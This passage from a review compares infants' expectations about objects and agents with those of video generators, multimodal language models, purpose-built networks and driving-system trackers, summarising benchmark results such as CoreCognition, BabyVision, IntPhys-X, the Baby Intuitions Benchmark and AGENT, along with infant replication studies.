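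The third part moves an object past its tipping point in 30 small steps, with four scenes for each of four tasks. For the three video generators tested, the event was at most six percentage points more common on the side where it should happen. Each generator tended to produce the same outcome throughout a task, even far from the tipping point. For two language models, the differences were 58 and 62 points, although they started predicting the event too early.

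The pictures contain enough information to predict the outcome. Gemini 4 Argon solved 87.3% of the realistic pairs by looking at them and 93.3% when it could write code to measure them. In the sweeps, measuring raised the share of correct answers from 74.2% to over 99%. Letting it run a physics engine as well changed only four of 761 answers. The hard part of these tasks is measuring the scene, after which the outcome is easy to predict.

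Luo and colleagues also tested the generators with prompts that stated the correct outcome. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, and every other model improved too. Using only one judge made success slightly easier in this comparison, but that explains very little of the gain. The generators can often draw the right event when the prompt specifies it, but even the best one got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong.

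### What is inside and what reaches the video

The probes and the Flip Test measure different abilities. Esmati and colleagues gave a generator a complete video, including any impossible event, and looked for a trace of that event in its features. In the Flip Test, a generator gets only the first frame and has to produce what follows. A network could have features that distinguish finished events without using the present scene to determine what happens next. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, whereas nothing in the Flip Test helps turn the information inside a generator into the right outcome.

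Luo and colleagues conclude that video generators fail mainly at reading the state of the scene. Their results show that the outcome hardly depends on the cube's position, but they don't show where the information is lost. The position might be readable from the generator's features yet have no effect on the outcome, as with the counting networks whose features contained a number that the networks did not use. Researchers could check this by training a probe to tell from the features whether the cube's centre is past the edge, but Luo and colleagues did not do so.

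*LikePhys* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a generator uses what it has learned. It adds noise to matched pairs of physically possible and impossible videos and compares how well the generator removes it. Lower error on the possible video counts as a preference for it. The method needs no probe because the generator was trained to remove noise. Generators had trouble with complex and chaotic motion, but larger ones did better. A preference for the possible video doesn't guarantee that the generator will produce physically possible videos itself.

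In *PhysTrace*, Yoo, Jung and colleagues (2026) had six video generators redraw the part of an IntPhys 2 video where the possible and impossible versions differ. During generation, a program pulled the new video towards both the possible and impossible endings, but more strongly towards the nearer one. People judged 47 to 52% of the results impossible when the generators started from pure noise, and 61 to 70% when the generators started from an equal mix of noise and a blend of the two endings.

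WAN-1.3B had the best probe results of the generators, but when it started from pure noise, people judged 48% of its videos impossible. If it used information about plausibility to guide its output, it should have reached the possible ending much more often. However, the generators processed video in short, overlapping pieces, which for WAN-1.3B were 81 frames long, or about 1.4 seconds of the original. If an object had gone out of sight earlier than that, the generator may have had no information about what was hidden.

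## Object and physics tests for models that answer in words

Researchers can ask a multimodal language model where a ball went, instead of inferring its expectations from prediction errors or generated videos. Such a model feeds an encoder's features and the question into a language model, which writes a reply. The replies are easy to score, but a model can answer correctly by relying on text it was trained on, without using the picture, or answer incorrectly because of how the question is worded.

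### Wording, frames and knowledge from text

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 models with ten instructions and with none. Telling a model to think step by step or promising it a $200 tip had little effect. A short definition of the concept behind the question raised accuracy by more than 6%, either because it supplied missing knowledge or prompted models to use knowledge they already had. Small models can be more sensitive to wording. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning often made models with fewer than four billion weights less accurate.

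Models usually receive a video as a handful of still frames. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of frames from 3 to 16 and found that more frames did not consistently help. Their videos showed slow events, such as pouring water. For fast events, the number of frames matters even to people. Villar-Corrales and colleagues asked people whether sounds matched the timing of computer-made videos, and the answers were right 95% of the time at 30 frames a second but only 72% at two.

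Knowledge from text is harder to control for. Language models learn from a lot of text about the physical world, probably including descriptions of Piaget's experiments. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the picture by removing the picture or changing it so that the usual answer becomes wrong.

### Early and late abilities in CoreCognition

Li and colleagues' test, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities. Following Piaget, the researchers assigned the abilities to early, middle and late stages of childhood. The table shows scores for people and two OpenAI models on seven of the abilities. One of the two models, o1, reasons at length before answering and had the highest average of the models listed.

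| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | early | 79% | 63% | 64% |
| Object permanence | early | 88% | 53% | 57% |
| Intuitive physics | middle | 92% | 59% | 75% |
| Seeing from another's viewpoint | middle | 92% | 43% | 55% |
| Understanding intentions | late | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Mechanical reasoning | late | 88% | 78% | 85% |
| Tool use | late | 92% | 97% | 98% |
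| All 12 abilities | | 87% | 69% | 75% |

Models did best on the late abilities, which also improved most with model size. Seven of the nine early and middle abilities improved significantly less with size, and larger models were worse than smaller ones at seeing from another's viewpoint. On 10 of the 12 abilities, models that reason before answering did no better than similar models that do not.

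Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack core knowledge and that size alone won't provide it. This conclusion depends partly on how Li and colleagues sorted the abilities. They put understanding intentions in the last stage, whereas Spelke counts agents among the systems that infants start with. Some of the questions also require more than the infant tests do. In one kind of object-permanence question, a ball goes under one of several cups, the cups change places, and the model has to say where the ball is. A model could expect the ball to still be under a cup but lose track of which one. An infant watching the rotating screen only has to expect that the box is still there.

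### Concept hacking

Li and colleagues used a method they call concept hacking to distinguish knowledge from shortcuts. They altered 45 of their scenes to reverse the right answer while keeping the question and surroundings the same.

One scene shows a bridge running out to sea, and the question is whether it gets narrower. The bridge has the same width throughout and only looks narrower because of the distance. In the altered picture, it really does taper. How wide something looks depends on its distance:

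apparent width ∝ real width ÷ distance

Suppose the bridge is 4 metres wide and its visible part runs from 10 to 40 metres away. The far end then looks a quarter as wide as the near end. If the far end is really 2 metres wide, it looks an eighth as wide as the near end. The sides converge in both pictures, so a viewer has to judge whether they converge more than distance alone would explain.

| Original bridge | Tapering bridge | Interpretation |
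|---|---|---|
| right | right | the model understands that distance changes apparent width |
| right | wrong | it gives the usual answer for this kind of picture |
| wrong | right | it takes all apparent narrowing as real |
| wrong | wrong | it lacks the concept |

A model that always answers that the bridge stays the same width gets every original right and every altered version wrong. The third row counts as a lack of knowledge because the same mistaken belief produces both answers.

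Most models scored above chance on both versions, but unlike people, almost none did equally well on both. Several models, including GPT-4o, scored well on the original scenes but below chance on the altered ones. When the bridge really tapered, GPT-4o wrongly described the narrowing as an illusion created by converging lines.

This explanation is correct for ordinary bridges, so GPT-4o had the general idea. It may have failed to measure the bridge, or may not have tried. Concept hacking can show that a model is answering from habit, but a wrong answer to the altered scene doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or sees poorly.

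### Coins, straws, playdough and water

Luo and colleagues used the same kind of control with videos of conservation, the principle that the amount of something stays the same when only its shape or arrangement changes. In one video, a hand spreads out a row of coins. In the matching video, it also adds a coin. Other pairs show straws, playdough or water, and in some of the water videos a little stays behind in the first glass. The test had 192 pairs, and each question had three possible answers.

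| | Amount unchanged | Amount changed | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 33.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 (smallest) | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 11% |

The smallest InternVL model answered "the same" almost every time, so it would score very well on a test that used only the standard videos. Across the 112 models, those that did better when the amount stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed. Luo and colleagues compare the pair scores with a chance level of 33%, which is the chance level for one question. Guessing on both gives ⅓ × ⅓, or 11%, so the best models did much better than chance, though 82 of the 112 scored below 10%.

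Luo and colleagues then gave 62 of the models blank white pictures instead of video frames. More than 70% of the answers were still "the same". On real videos in which the amount did not change, models averaged only about 60% correct, so they would have scored higher on those questions with blank pictures. The researchers conclude that the models' main weakness is extracting what happened from the video, not a lack of knowledge.

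The results with blank pictures are weak evidence that the models understand conservation. In the coin question, "the same" was the only answer that began with "Yes", so a tendency to say yes would give a similar result. The researchers also gave 12 models detailed written descriptions of the videos, with or without the frames. The models still favoured "the same" for coins and straws, but tended to say that the amount of water or playdough had changed. This suggests that poor vision isn't the only problem, although another model wrote the descriptions and may have left out a detail that mattered, such as water remaining in the first glass.

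### Comparisons with children

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a test of 388 visual puzzles, such as mazes, folded paper and pictures that differ in a small detail. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. When the task was to count the blocks in a pile, including hidden ones, adults were always right and no model scored above 21%.

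Twenty children from each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12) took a shortened version of the test with 20 puzzles. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. These comparisons are rough because the children came from one school and their test was short. Each puzzle is a single still picture, so the test doesn't measure whether a model expects a hidden object to persist.

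Chen and colleagues think models fail because they lose detail when they turn shapes and lines into words. For example, when a model tries to follow one line through a tangle, its description often switches to another line at a crossing. If words were the only obstacle, models that can draw their answers should do better. They gave 280 of the puzzles to three image generators, and none solved a single maze. Being able to draw the answer was not enough, but these were different models from those that answered in words, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation.

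LEVANTE-bench compares models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Its six tasks cover vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, other people's beliefs, visual patterns and mental rotation. In the mental rotation task, the child or model decides which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third and which is its mirror image. Larger models did well on the language and mathematics tasks, but on mental rotation every model, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

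Tan and colleagues also compared which questions were hard for children and for models. Flat shapes were easier to rotate than solid ones for children but harder for models. On mathematics and sentence understanding, the smallest models made mistakes similar to those of less able children, and larger models were a closer match for more able children. A model can therefore resemble a child on one task and not on another, so giving it a single mental age is misleading.

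### Learning by trial and error

Children push, drop and stack things, whereas most models learn only from recorded examples. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference explains part of the gap. They trained Qwen3-VL, a model with eight billion weights, on 10,000 pictures of towers of two to four blocks. In one condition, the model tried 16 answers for each picture and received a reward for each based on whether the answer was right or how stable the resulting tower would be. In the other, it learned from correct answers.

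A model trained to judge whether a tower was stable scored 0.94 after learning by trial and error and 0.97 after learning from examples, where 1 is a perfect score. On photographs of real wooden towers, its scores fell to 0.60 and 0.59, below the human average and not far above guessing.

The model also learned to give the distance needed to centre a misplaced top block, and scored almost the full 20 points with either method. When the block lay on the floor beside the tower, the model again had to move it sideways to the centre, but scored about zero, so it hadn't learned a general rule linking distance in the picture to the size of the move.

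Even before this training, a probe trained on the model's features could tell whether a tower was stable much more accurately than the model could in its answers. The researchers warn that a few pixels along the middle of the picture reveal the answer, so the probe may not have detected anything like an understanding of balance. Still, the information was available and the model did not use it, so this failure differs from one in which the encoder loses the relevant detail.

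The model had little chance to benefit from trial and error in this experiment. It usually saw one picture, gave one answer and received a number, without ever seeing the tower fall. Training with three pictures, which showed the results of two earlier moves, didn't transfer to the single-picture task either. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues leave open whether longer interaction would work better.

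### What the latest models can and cannot do

Most of these scores come from models that have since been replaced, and some of the gaps have narrowed or closed. By June 2026, LLM Stats' *BabyVision Leaderboard* listed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 68.5%, almost 19 points above the best score in January but still well below the adults' score. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon now matches people on this test with a score of 0.586, on a scale where a random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

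Current models also do well on some questions about what happens next. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, gets most of the Flip Test's realistic picture pairs right. But on IntPhys 2, where events unfold over time and objects go out of sight, even GPT-6 Astra still scores well below people.

IntPhys-X, which Villar-Corrales and colleagues released in November 2026, requires both sight and sound. Each question gives either a sound and two silent videos or a silent video and two sounds, and the model must pick the option that comes from the same event. For example, one video might show two drum strikes and the other three. In the part without extra context, where guessing gives 50%, Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65.3%. JEP-AV, the self-supervised encoder that learns from video and sound together, averaged 65.5% by picking the option whose features were more similar to those of the given sound or video.

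| What has to match | People | Gemini-4 Argon | JEP-AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events, synthetic | 99% | 56% | 74% |
| Timing, synthetic | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| Size, synthetic | 90% | 66% | 51% |
| Material, synthetic | 97% | 59% | 46% |
| Location, synthetic | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Number of events, real | 99% | 78% | 77% |
| Timing, real | 95% | 76% | 78% |
| Size, real | 91% | 70% | 63% |
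| Material, real | 94% | 79% | 67% |

JEP-AV and Argon had similar averages but different strengths. JEP-AV was much better at number and timing in the synthetic clips, and Argon was better at size and material. Some of the language models receive fewer than two frames a second, which would make timing hard for anyone. But people scored 93% on synthetic timing at five frames a second, so a low frame rate explains poor scores only for the models with the lowest frame rates.

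Argon's score for material fell from 79% on real recordings to 59% on synthetic minimal pairs, in which only the material differed. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suggest that language models recall how familiar objects usually sound instead of working out the material from the clip. However, the score of JEP-AV, which learned without text, fell by about as much. The synthetic clips may have been unlike the data both models were trained on, or both models may have learned which sounds usually go with which objects.

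The second part of IntPhys-X includes a task with a hidden ball. Each question first shows which unfamiliar sound goes with which movement of three cups. The model then hears a series of sounds and must choose the picture that shows where the ball ends up. People got 84% right, while no model did better than chance (Argon scored 51%).

Poor hearing is unlikely to be the only reason Argon failed, because the model could link new sounds to actions to some extent. It scored 61% on a similar task with characters moving on a grid, where the order of the moves doesn't matter, and 76% when the prompt hinted that counting the sounds was enough. With the cups, it also has to update the ball's position after every move, in the right order and without seeing the moves. A model could fail at this step even if it sees and hears well and correctly says that the ball still exists.

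## Expectations about agents in infants and in machines

People and animals can start moving by themselves, while balls, blocks and cups move only when something pushes them or takes away their support. Spelke treats infants' knowledge of agents as a core system separate from their knowledge of objects. Seeing something as an agent means expecting it to have goals, take an efficient route to them and act on what it can perceive. People can see even things without faces or limbs as agents. In a short film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944, two triangles and a circle move around a flat scene, and viewers see the large triangle chasing the other two shapes.

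### Goals, efficient routes and beliefs

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes the two infant experiments that most later work builds on. In 1998, Amanda Woodward showed infants of five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left instead of a toy bear on the right. After the toys changed places, the hand reached either right for the ball, a new movement toward the same goal, or left for the bear, a familiar movement toward a new goal. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the bear, as if they had expected it to go for the ball wherever the ball was.

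In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a small circle that repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach a big circle. They then removed the obstacle. The small circle either made the same jump, which was now a detour, or went straight across. Infants looked longer at the jump, although it was the more familiar movement, suggesting that they expected the circle to go straight. Infants who had seen the circle jump with nothing in its way from the start did not look longer at the jump, so it was not simply more interesting to watch.

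Later studies found similar expectations at younger ages. *Better Together* (Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that infants as young as three months expect agents to act efficiently, and that nine-month-olds do not attribute a goal to an agent whose route is inefficient. By 10 months, infants can also infer an agent's preferences from its effort. If an agent overcomes a bigger obstacle for one object than for another, infants expect it to choose that object when it can have either.

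Evidence that infants consider what an agent has perceived is more controversial. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the best-known experiment, in which 15-month-olds saw an actor leave a toy in one place. The toy moved while the actor was away. Infants looked longer when the actor searched in the toy's new place than in the old one, as if they expected people to act on outdated beliefs. But they might have predicted the search from something simpler than a belief, and researchers still dispute how well such findings replicate.

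All of these experiments measure looking time, which novelty also affects. However, most of the studies that Kunin and colleagues combined were about agents, and novelty alone did not seem to explain the longer looking they found. The evidence for expectations about goals and efficiency is therefore stronger than the evidence from any one of these experiments.

### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested whether infants also prefer agents who treat others well. Infants watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. A helper pushed the climber up, and a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

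Other laboratories could not always replicate this result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, even though the experimenters followed detailed advice from Hamlin. ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories at once, then took up the hill experiment as its project ManyBabies 4.

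In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants aged 5½ to 10½ months in 37 laboratories and could use data from 567. Of the infants who saw characters help or hinder a climber, 49.3% chose the helper. In a control condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object, and 55.9% of infants chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other. A study this large would easily have detected a preference as strong as the one in the original study, where 26 of 28 infants chose the helper. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier estimates, is absent at these ages, or develops later.

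One reply, in PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?*, is that ManyBabies 4 replaced the live puppet show with a video, and that an earlier failure seemed to come from where the characters' eyes pointed. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first decade, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), who include Hamlin, found it difficult to tell whether the result reflected infants' preferences, the chosen method or something else, such as an effect of the COVID-19 pandemic.

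Video alone is unlikely to be the explanation. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants recorded puppet shows online in which one puppet returned a lost ball and another took it away. Infants looked more at the helper. However, the event was different from the hill, the infants were older, and they showed their preference by looking instead of reaching. Any of these differences could matter.

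In two further experiments, each puppet acted out of character in one of five events. When that event came last, infants preferred the more helpful puppet in one planned analysis but not in others. When it came first, they showed no preference. Even if infants do prefer helpers, the preference seems to depend on very consistent behaviour.

In a 2025 study, five-day-olds preferred to look at helping events over hindering ones, according to the notes for *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, an interview with Hamlin. A newborn could have this preference without judging the characters, so the result doesn't settle whether the reaching preference is real. The notes also mention Hamlin's recent difficulty in repeating classic findings in the laboratory, though not online. ManyBabies 4 doesn't count against the findings on goals, since an infant could understand that the climber wants to get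 up the hill and still not care who helps.

### Expecting cooperation

Vizmathy and colleagues tested whether infants expect agents to work together even when it takes more effort. In each of three studies, 24 infants aged 14 months watched animations of two agents on their way to two apples. The lead agent chose one of two routes, the other agent followed, and both had to push obstacles out of the way. The table shows how many seconds the infants looked.

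| Study | Harder route | Easier route | Looking, harder | Looking, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two large blocks, one for each agent | two small blocks, one for each agent | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| 2 | one very large block, pushed together | two small blocks, one for each agent | 6.0 | 7.5 |

In the first study, infants looked longer when the lead agent chose the harder route (p = 0.018), as they would if they expected agents to save effort. In the second study, the harder route needed as many pushes as in the first, but the agents pushed together. Infants looked longer when the lead agent chose the easier route, where the agents acted separately (p = 0.024). Vizmathy and colleagues conclude that infants expect agents to prefer cooperation, even when it takes more effort.

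The animations allow a simpler explanation of the second result. The agents pushed the shared block at the same time but separate blocks at different times, so infants may have lost interest sooner in the synchronised movement. In a third study, the agents had to cooperate on both routes, and infants gave no sign of expecting the easier one. Infants may not work out the effort of joint actions as they do for individual ones. But the easier route saved each agent only one push in this study, compared with two in the others, so the difference may have been too small to notice.

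### Physical and psychological surprise in the brain

If infants have separate systems for objects and agents, the brain might process a physically impossible event differently from an unexpected action. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* (Liu, Lydic and colleagues, 2024) looked for this difference with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In the study, 49 adults watched videos like those psychologists show infants. In some, solid objects passed through each other, and in others, an agent changed its goal or took an inefficient route.

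Early visual areas did not respond differently to expected and unexpected events. Regions that are active in many kinds of demanding task responded more to unexpected events, both physical events and agents' actions. The left supramarginal gyrus, which is involved in predicting how objects move, responded more to unexpected physical events in particular. Both kinds of surprise therefore seem to involve general attention, and physical surprise also seems to involve processing specific to it.

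The result from the early visual areas is evidence against the idea that people react to these videos only because the impossible version looks different. But it comes from adults, and infants' brains may respond differently. The planned analysis of the first 17 adults found no consistent effects across the whole brain. Liu and colleagues then looked at particular regions and preregistered those for a second experiment with 32 other adults, which makes findings that appeared in both experiments much more credible.

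### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues adapted the infant experiments into a test for machines, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, in which simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Each episode starts with eight short clips in which an agent behaves consistently, for example by always going to a blue object and ignoring a red one. In a ninth clip, the objects have swapped places, and the agent goes either to the blue object in its new position or to the red object, which is now where the blue one used to be.

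Before the test, a network trains on 28,000 simpler episodes. In some, an agent crosses the grid to a single object. In others, the agent chooses between two objects right beside it or uses a key to escape from behind a green barrier. In still others, a new agent takes over partway through. No training episode contains an unexpected event. To do well in the test, a network has to combine what it learned in different episodes, such as how agents cross the grid and that each agent keeps choosing the object it prefers.

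Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks. Two predicted the agent's next movement, one by averaging information from the familiarisation clips without regard to order and the other by processing the frames in sequence. The third predicted the next video frame. The researchers measured a network's surprise as its largest prediction error at any step of the ninth clip. The table shows how often surprise was higher for the event that should have been more surprising, where chance is 50%.

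| What should be more surprising | Movement, averaged | Movement, in sequence | Next frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to the object it used to ignore | 26% | 48% | 48% |
| The original agent does this, compared with a new agent | 49% | 48% | 50% |
| It does this when it could have reached its usual object | 77% | 82% | 74% |
| It repeats an old path that is now a detour | 94% | 93% | 99% |
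| An efficient agent takes a detour, compared with one that always did | 74% | 57% | 50% |
| It fetches the key when no barrier blocks the object | 47% | 57% | 63% |

The networks predicted efficient movement well, but they seldom used what the agent had done before. Those that processed frames in sequence tended to predict that the agent would go to the nearer object, whichever one it had preferred. The network that scored 26% did well below chance because it had learned to predict the agent's usual location instead of its usual object. In Woodward's experiment, this would be like expecting the hand to reach left, whichever toy was there.

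### Infants and networks on the same videos

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed 11-month-olds videos from this benchmark over Zoom. The larger of their two experiments included 58 infants, 47 to 49 of whom completed each task. They then tested five trained copies of each type of network on the same videos.

| Task | Infants | Networks |
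|---|---|---|
| Goal is an object, not a place | looked longer at the unexpected event (p = 0.049) | predicted the old place, or neither |
| Efficient agent takes a detour | looked longer at the unexpected event (p = 0.008) | more surprised by the detour |
| Inefficient agent takes another detour | no reliable difference (p = 0.119) | did not predict an efficient route |
| Original agent or new agent changes object | no reliable difference (p = 0.071) | no difference |
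| Usual object is out of reach | no reliable difference (p = 0.891) | only the next-frame network seemed to succeed |
| Agent fetches a key it doesn't need | no reliable difference (p = 0.853) | seemed to succeed, but only when the barrier was gone |

Infants also succeeded on the first two tasks in a smaller experiment, so those results have some support beyond a single sample. The infants' clearest advantage over the networks was knowing that a goal belongs to an object. Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants, unlike the networks, expect efficiency from a previously inefficient agent, but this is much less certain. The infants showed no reliable difference on this task, and the conclusion relies on their results not differing reliably from those for the efficient agent.

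The lack of a reliable effect in four tasks may reflect the videos more than the infants' expectations. In earlier studies, infants understood the use of a tool when they already knew how it worked or had tried it themselves, but the tool in these videos, a triangle that opens a green barrier, was new to them. In the task with two agents, the new agent appeared only in the expected event, so its novelty could have held the infants' attention during that event.

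Stojnić and colleagues compared infants' looking times with networks' surprise by putting both on a common scale and calculating the typical difference across the six tasks. The networks differed from infants by 0.30 to 0.49, while an imaginary model with no expectations differed by only 0.14. The networks did not resemble infants, but this is partly because infants reacted weakly to most of the tasks, so a system that passed all six would not resemble them either.

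### Inferring a goal by assuming good planning

A program can instead start with the assumption that agents plan. Given a goal and a map, a planner works out a good route. Inverse planning goes the other way and asks which goal would make the observed route a good one. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a model that does this for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. It calculates the probability of each possible step from its cost:

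P(step | goal) = exp(−*β* × cost) ÷ sum of exp(−*β* × cost) over all possible steps

The cost of a step is the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with that step. *β* measures the agent's efficiency. When *β* is zero, the agent moves at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably the agent takes the shortest route.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a ball four squares to its left and a bear four squares to its right. It can step only left or right, and *β* is 1. If it wants the bear, a route that starts with a step right is four squares long, and one that starts with a step left is six. The probability that it steps right is therefore:

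exp(−4) ÷ [exp(−4) + exp(−6)] = 0.88

If it wants the ball, the probability that it steps right is only 0.12.

In the eight earlier clips, the agent always chose the ball. The model starts with a weak assumption that either object is possible, which here counts as one imaginary choice of each. That makes nine choices of the ball and one of the bear, so the probability that the agent now wants the bear is 10%. When the agent takes a step to the right, Bayes' rule combines this starting probability with the evidence of the step:

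P(bear | right) = (0.10 × 0.88) ÷ (0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.12) = 0.45

Repeating the calculation after each step gives these results:

| Steps to the right | Probability that the goal is the bear |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 98% |

The model counts a large change in these probabilities as surprise. Here the probability of the bear rises by 88 percentage points. If the agent had gone left, the probability of the ball would have risen by only about 10 points, from 90% to almost 100%. The model also measures how much its estimate of the agent's efficiency changes and how improbable each observation is. It classifies the clip as implausible if any of the three measures is high.

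The same structure handles the other tasks. The model estimates *β* separately for each agent, so after eight clips of an agent taking pointless detours, it no longer predicts an efficient route for that agent. It does not carry one agent's preferences over to a new agent, and it excludes unreachable objects from the list of possible goals. On every task in the benchmark, it identified the more surprising event in at least 94.9% of pairs. It scored 99.7% on the preferred-object task, where the networks scored at or below chance.

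But the designers supplied most of what the networks had to learn. They programmed in the rules of the grid, including what a key does, and gave the model the position of everything in the scene instead of the video. The high score shows that assuming agents plan well is enough to solve these tasks when the model doesn't have to perceive the scene itself. It doesn't show that infants reason this way, since 11-month-olds gave no sign of solving several tasks that the model solves almost perfectly.

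### AGENT and the test of new situations

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on three-dimensional animations with walls, ramps, platforms and gaps in the floor. In its four kinds of scenario, agents pursue preferred objects, take efficient routes, make detours that imply a hidden obstacle, or reveal by their effort which object they value more. One or more familiarisation videos come before each test video. The 1,920 training trials, like those of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, contain only expected behaviour.

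The inverse-planning model, BIPaCK, builds an approximate copy of the scene in a physics engine. It uses the familiarisation videos to estimate how much the agent values each object and how much effort its movements take, then plans the route such an agent should take. The network, ToMnet-G, learns to turn the familiarisation videos into a summary of the agent and to predict the agent's path from that summary. For both models, surprise is the distance between the predicted and actual paths. In the main results, both models received the objects' true positions.

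| | People | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all types of trial | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| Tested on a type left out of training | not applicable | 65% | 94% |
| Tested on a scenario left out of training | not applicable | 71% | 94% |

The human figure is for one person's ratings. When Shu and colleagues averaged ten people's ratings, the average was right every time. ToMnet-G did almost as well as one person on types of trial it had trained on, but much worse on new types. In one type, the surprising video shows an agent going straight through a wall. When the researchers left this type out of training, ToMnet-G got only 5% of these pairs right, almost always rating the path through the wall as more expected. It had learned that agents take short paths but not that walls stop them, so a system also needs to get solidity right to predict what agents will do.

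Shu and colleagues conclude that a model needs knowledge of how agents plan, whether learned or built in. Their comparison doesn't show which approach is better in general, because BIPaCK had planning and physics built in, while ToMnet-G had to learn both from a small set of animations. More varied training might close the gap between the two models, as it did for some of the physical expectations that V-JEPA learned.

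### Beliefs and current models

These networks were small and trained on the benchmarks' own clips, so their failures are weak evidence about the large models of 2026. More recent tests that ask questions in words have mixed results. On CoreCognition, for example, o1 did better than people at understanding intentions but far worse at seeing from another's viewpoint. Neither the Baby Intuitions Benchmark nor AGENT tests false beliefs. Every agent in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark is assumed to know the whole grid, so a model can do well without tracking what the agent has seen.

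A world model is a system that predicts how a scene will change, and most represent only the scene's physical state. gen-ai.news' *World models that ignore human beliefs predict the wrong actions* (2026) describes Mental World Modeling, a framework from August 2026 that also represents what people in the scene believe, want and intend. Weaker language models using the framework predicted people's actions better than stronger models without it. As in inverse planning, designers decide which hidden causes of behaviour the system should represent, but this framework relies heavily on a language model.

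The hardest part was predicting how physical and mental states change together. In the experiment with 15-month-olds, the toy moves while the actor is away, so the actor still believes it is in its old place. Likewise, a pedestrian who looked just before a car came round the corner may step out as if the road were still clear. To predict that step, a system has to represent both the road as it is and the road as the pedestrian last saw it.

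## How driving systems keep account of hidden road users

A driving system needs a record that a pedestrian is there before it can predict whether they will step into the road. A detector, the network that finds people and vehicles in camera images or laser scans, often works on one frame at a time, so it outputs nothing for a person hidden behind a van. Engineers usually fill this gap with a tracker, a program that links detections from frame to frame. They write simple versions of permanence, continuity and solidity into the tracker.

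### Detect, predict, match and delete

Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, described a very simple pedestrian tracker called SORT. It repeats five steps for every frame:

1. Detect: a network draws a box around each person it finds. The tracker ignores boxes that the network rates at 50% probability or less.
2. Predict: for each person already on its list, the tracker calculates where the box should be now if the person has kept moving at the same speed.
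3. Match: it pairs predicted boxes with detected ones so that they overlap as much as possible overall, and rejects pairs that overlap too little.
4. Update: a formula called a Kalman filter combines each matched prediction and detection, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. If nothing matches, the prediction stands.
5. Create and delete: an unmatched detection starts a new track. The tracker deletes a track after a set number of frames without a match.

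Bewley and colleagues set that number to one. They ignored occlusion, arguing that it was very rare and that handling it would complicate the tracker. They also thought that assuming constant speed poorly predicted how people move. A person who comes back into view therefore gets a new identity.

Later trackers usually wait longer. The Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, documentation for part of an open-source driving system, gives a default lifetime of one second. The tracker's settings also include rough versions of the other two principles. For continuity, a detection can match a track only if the two are close enough, with a limit of 1 to 5 metres depending on the types of object. For solidity, the program removes the younger of two tracks if their boxes overlap too much.

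### Two seconds behind a van

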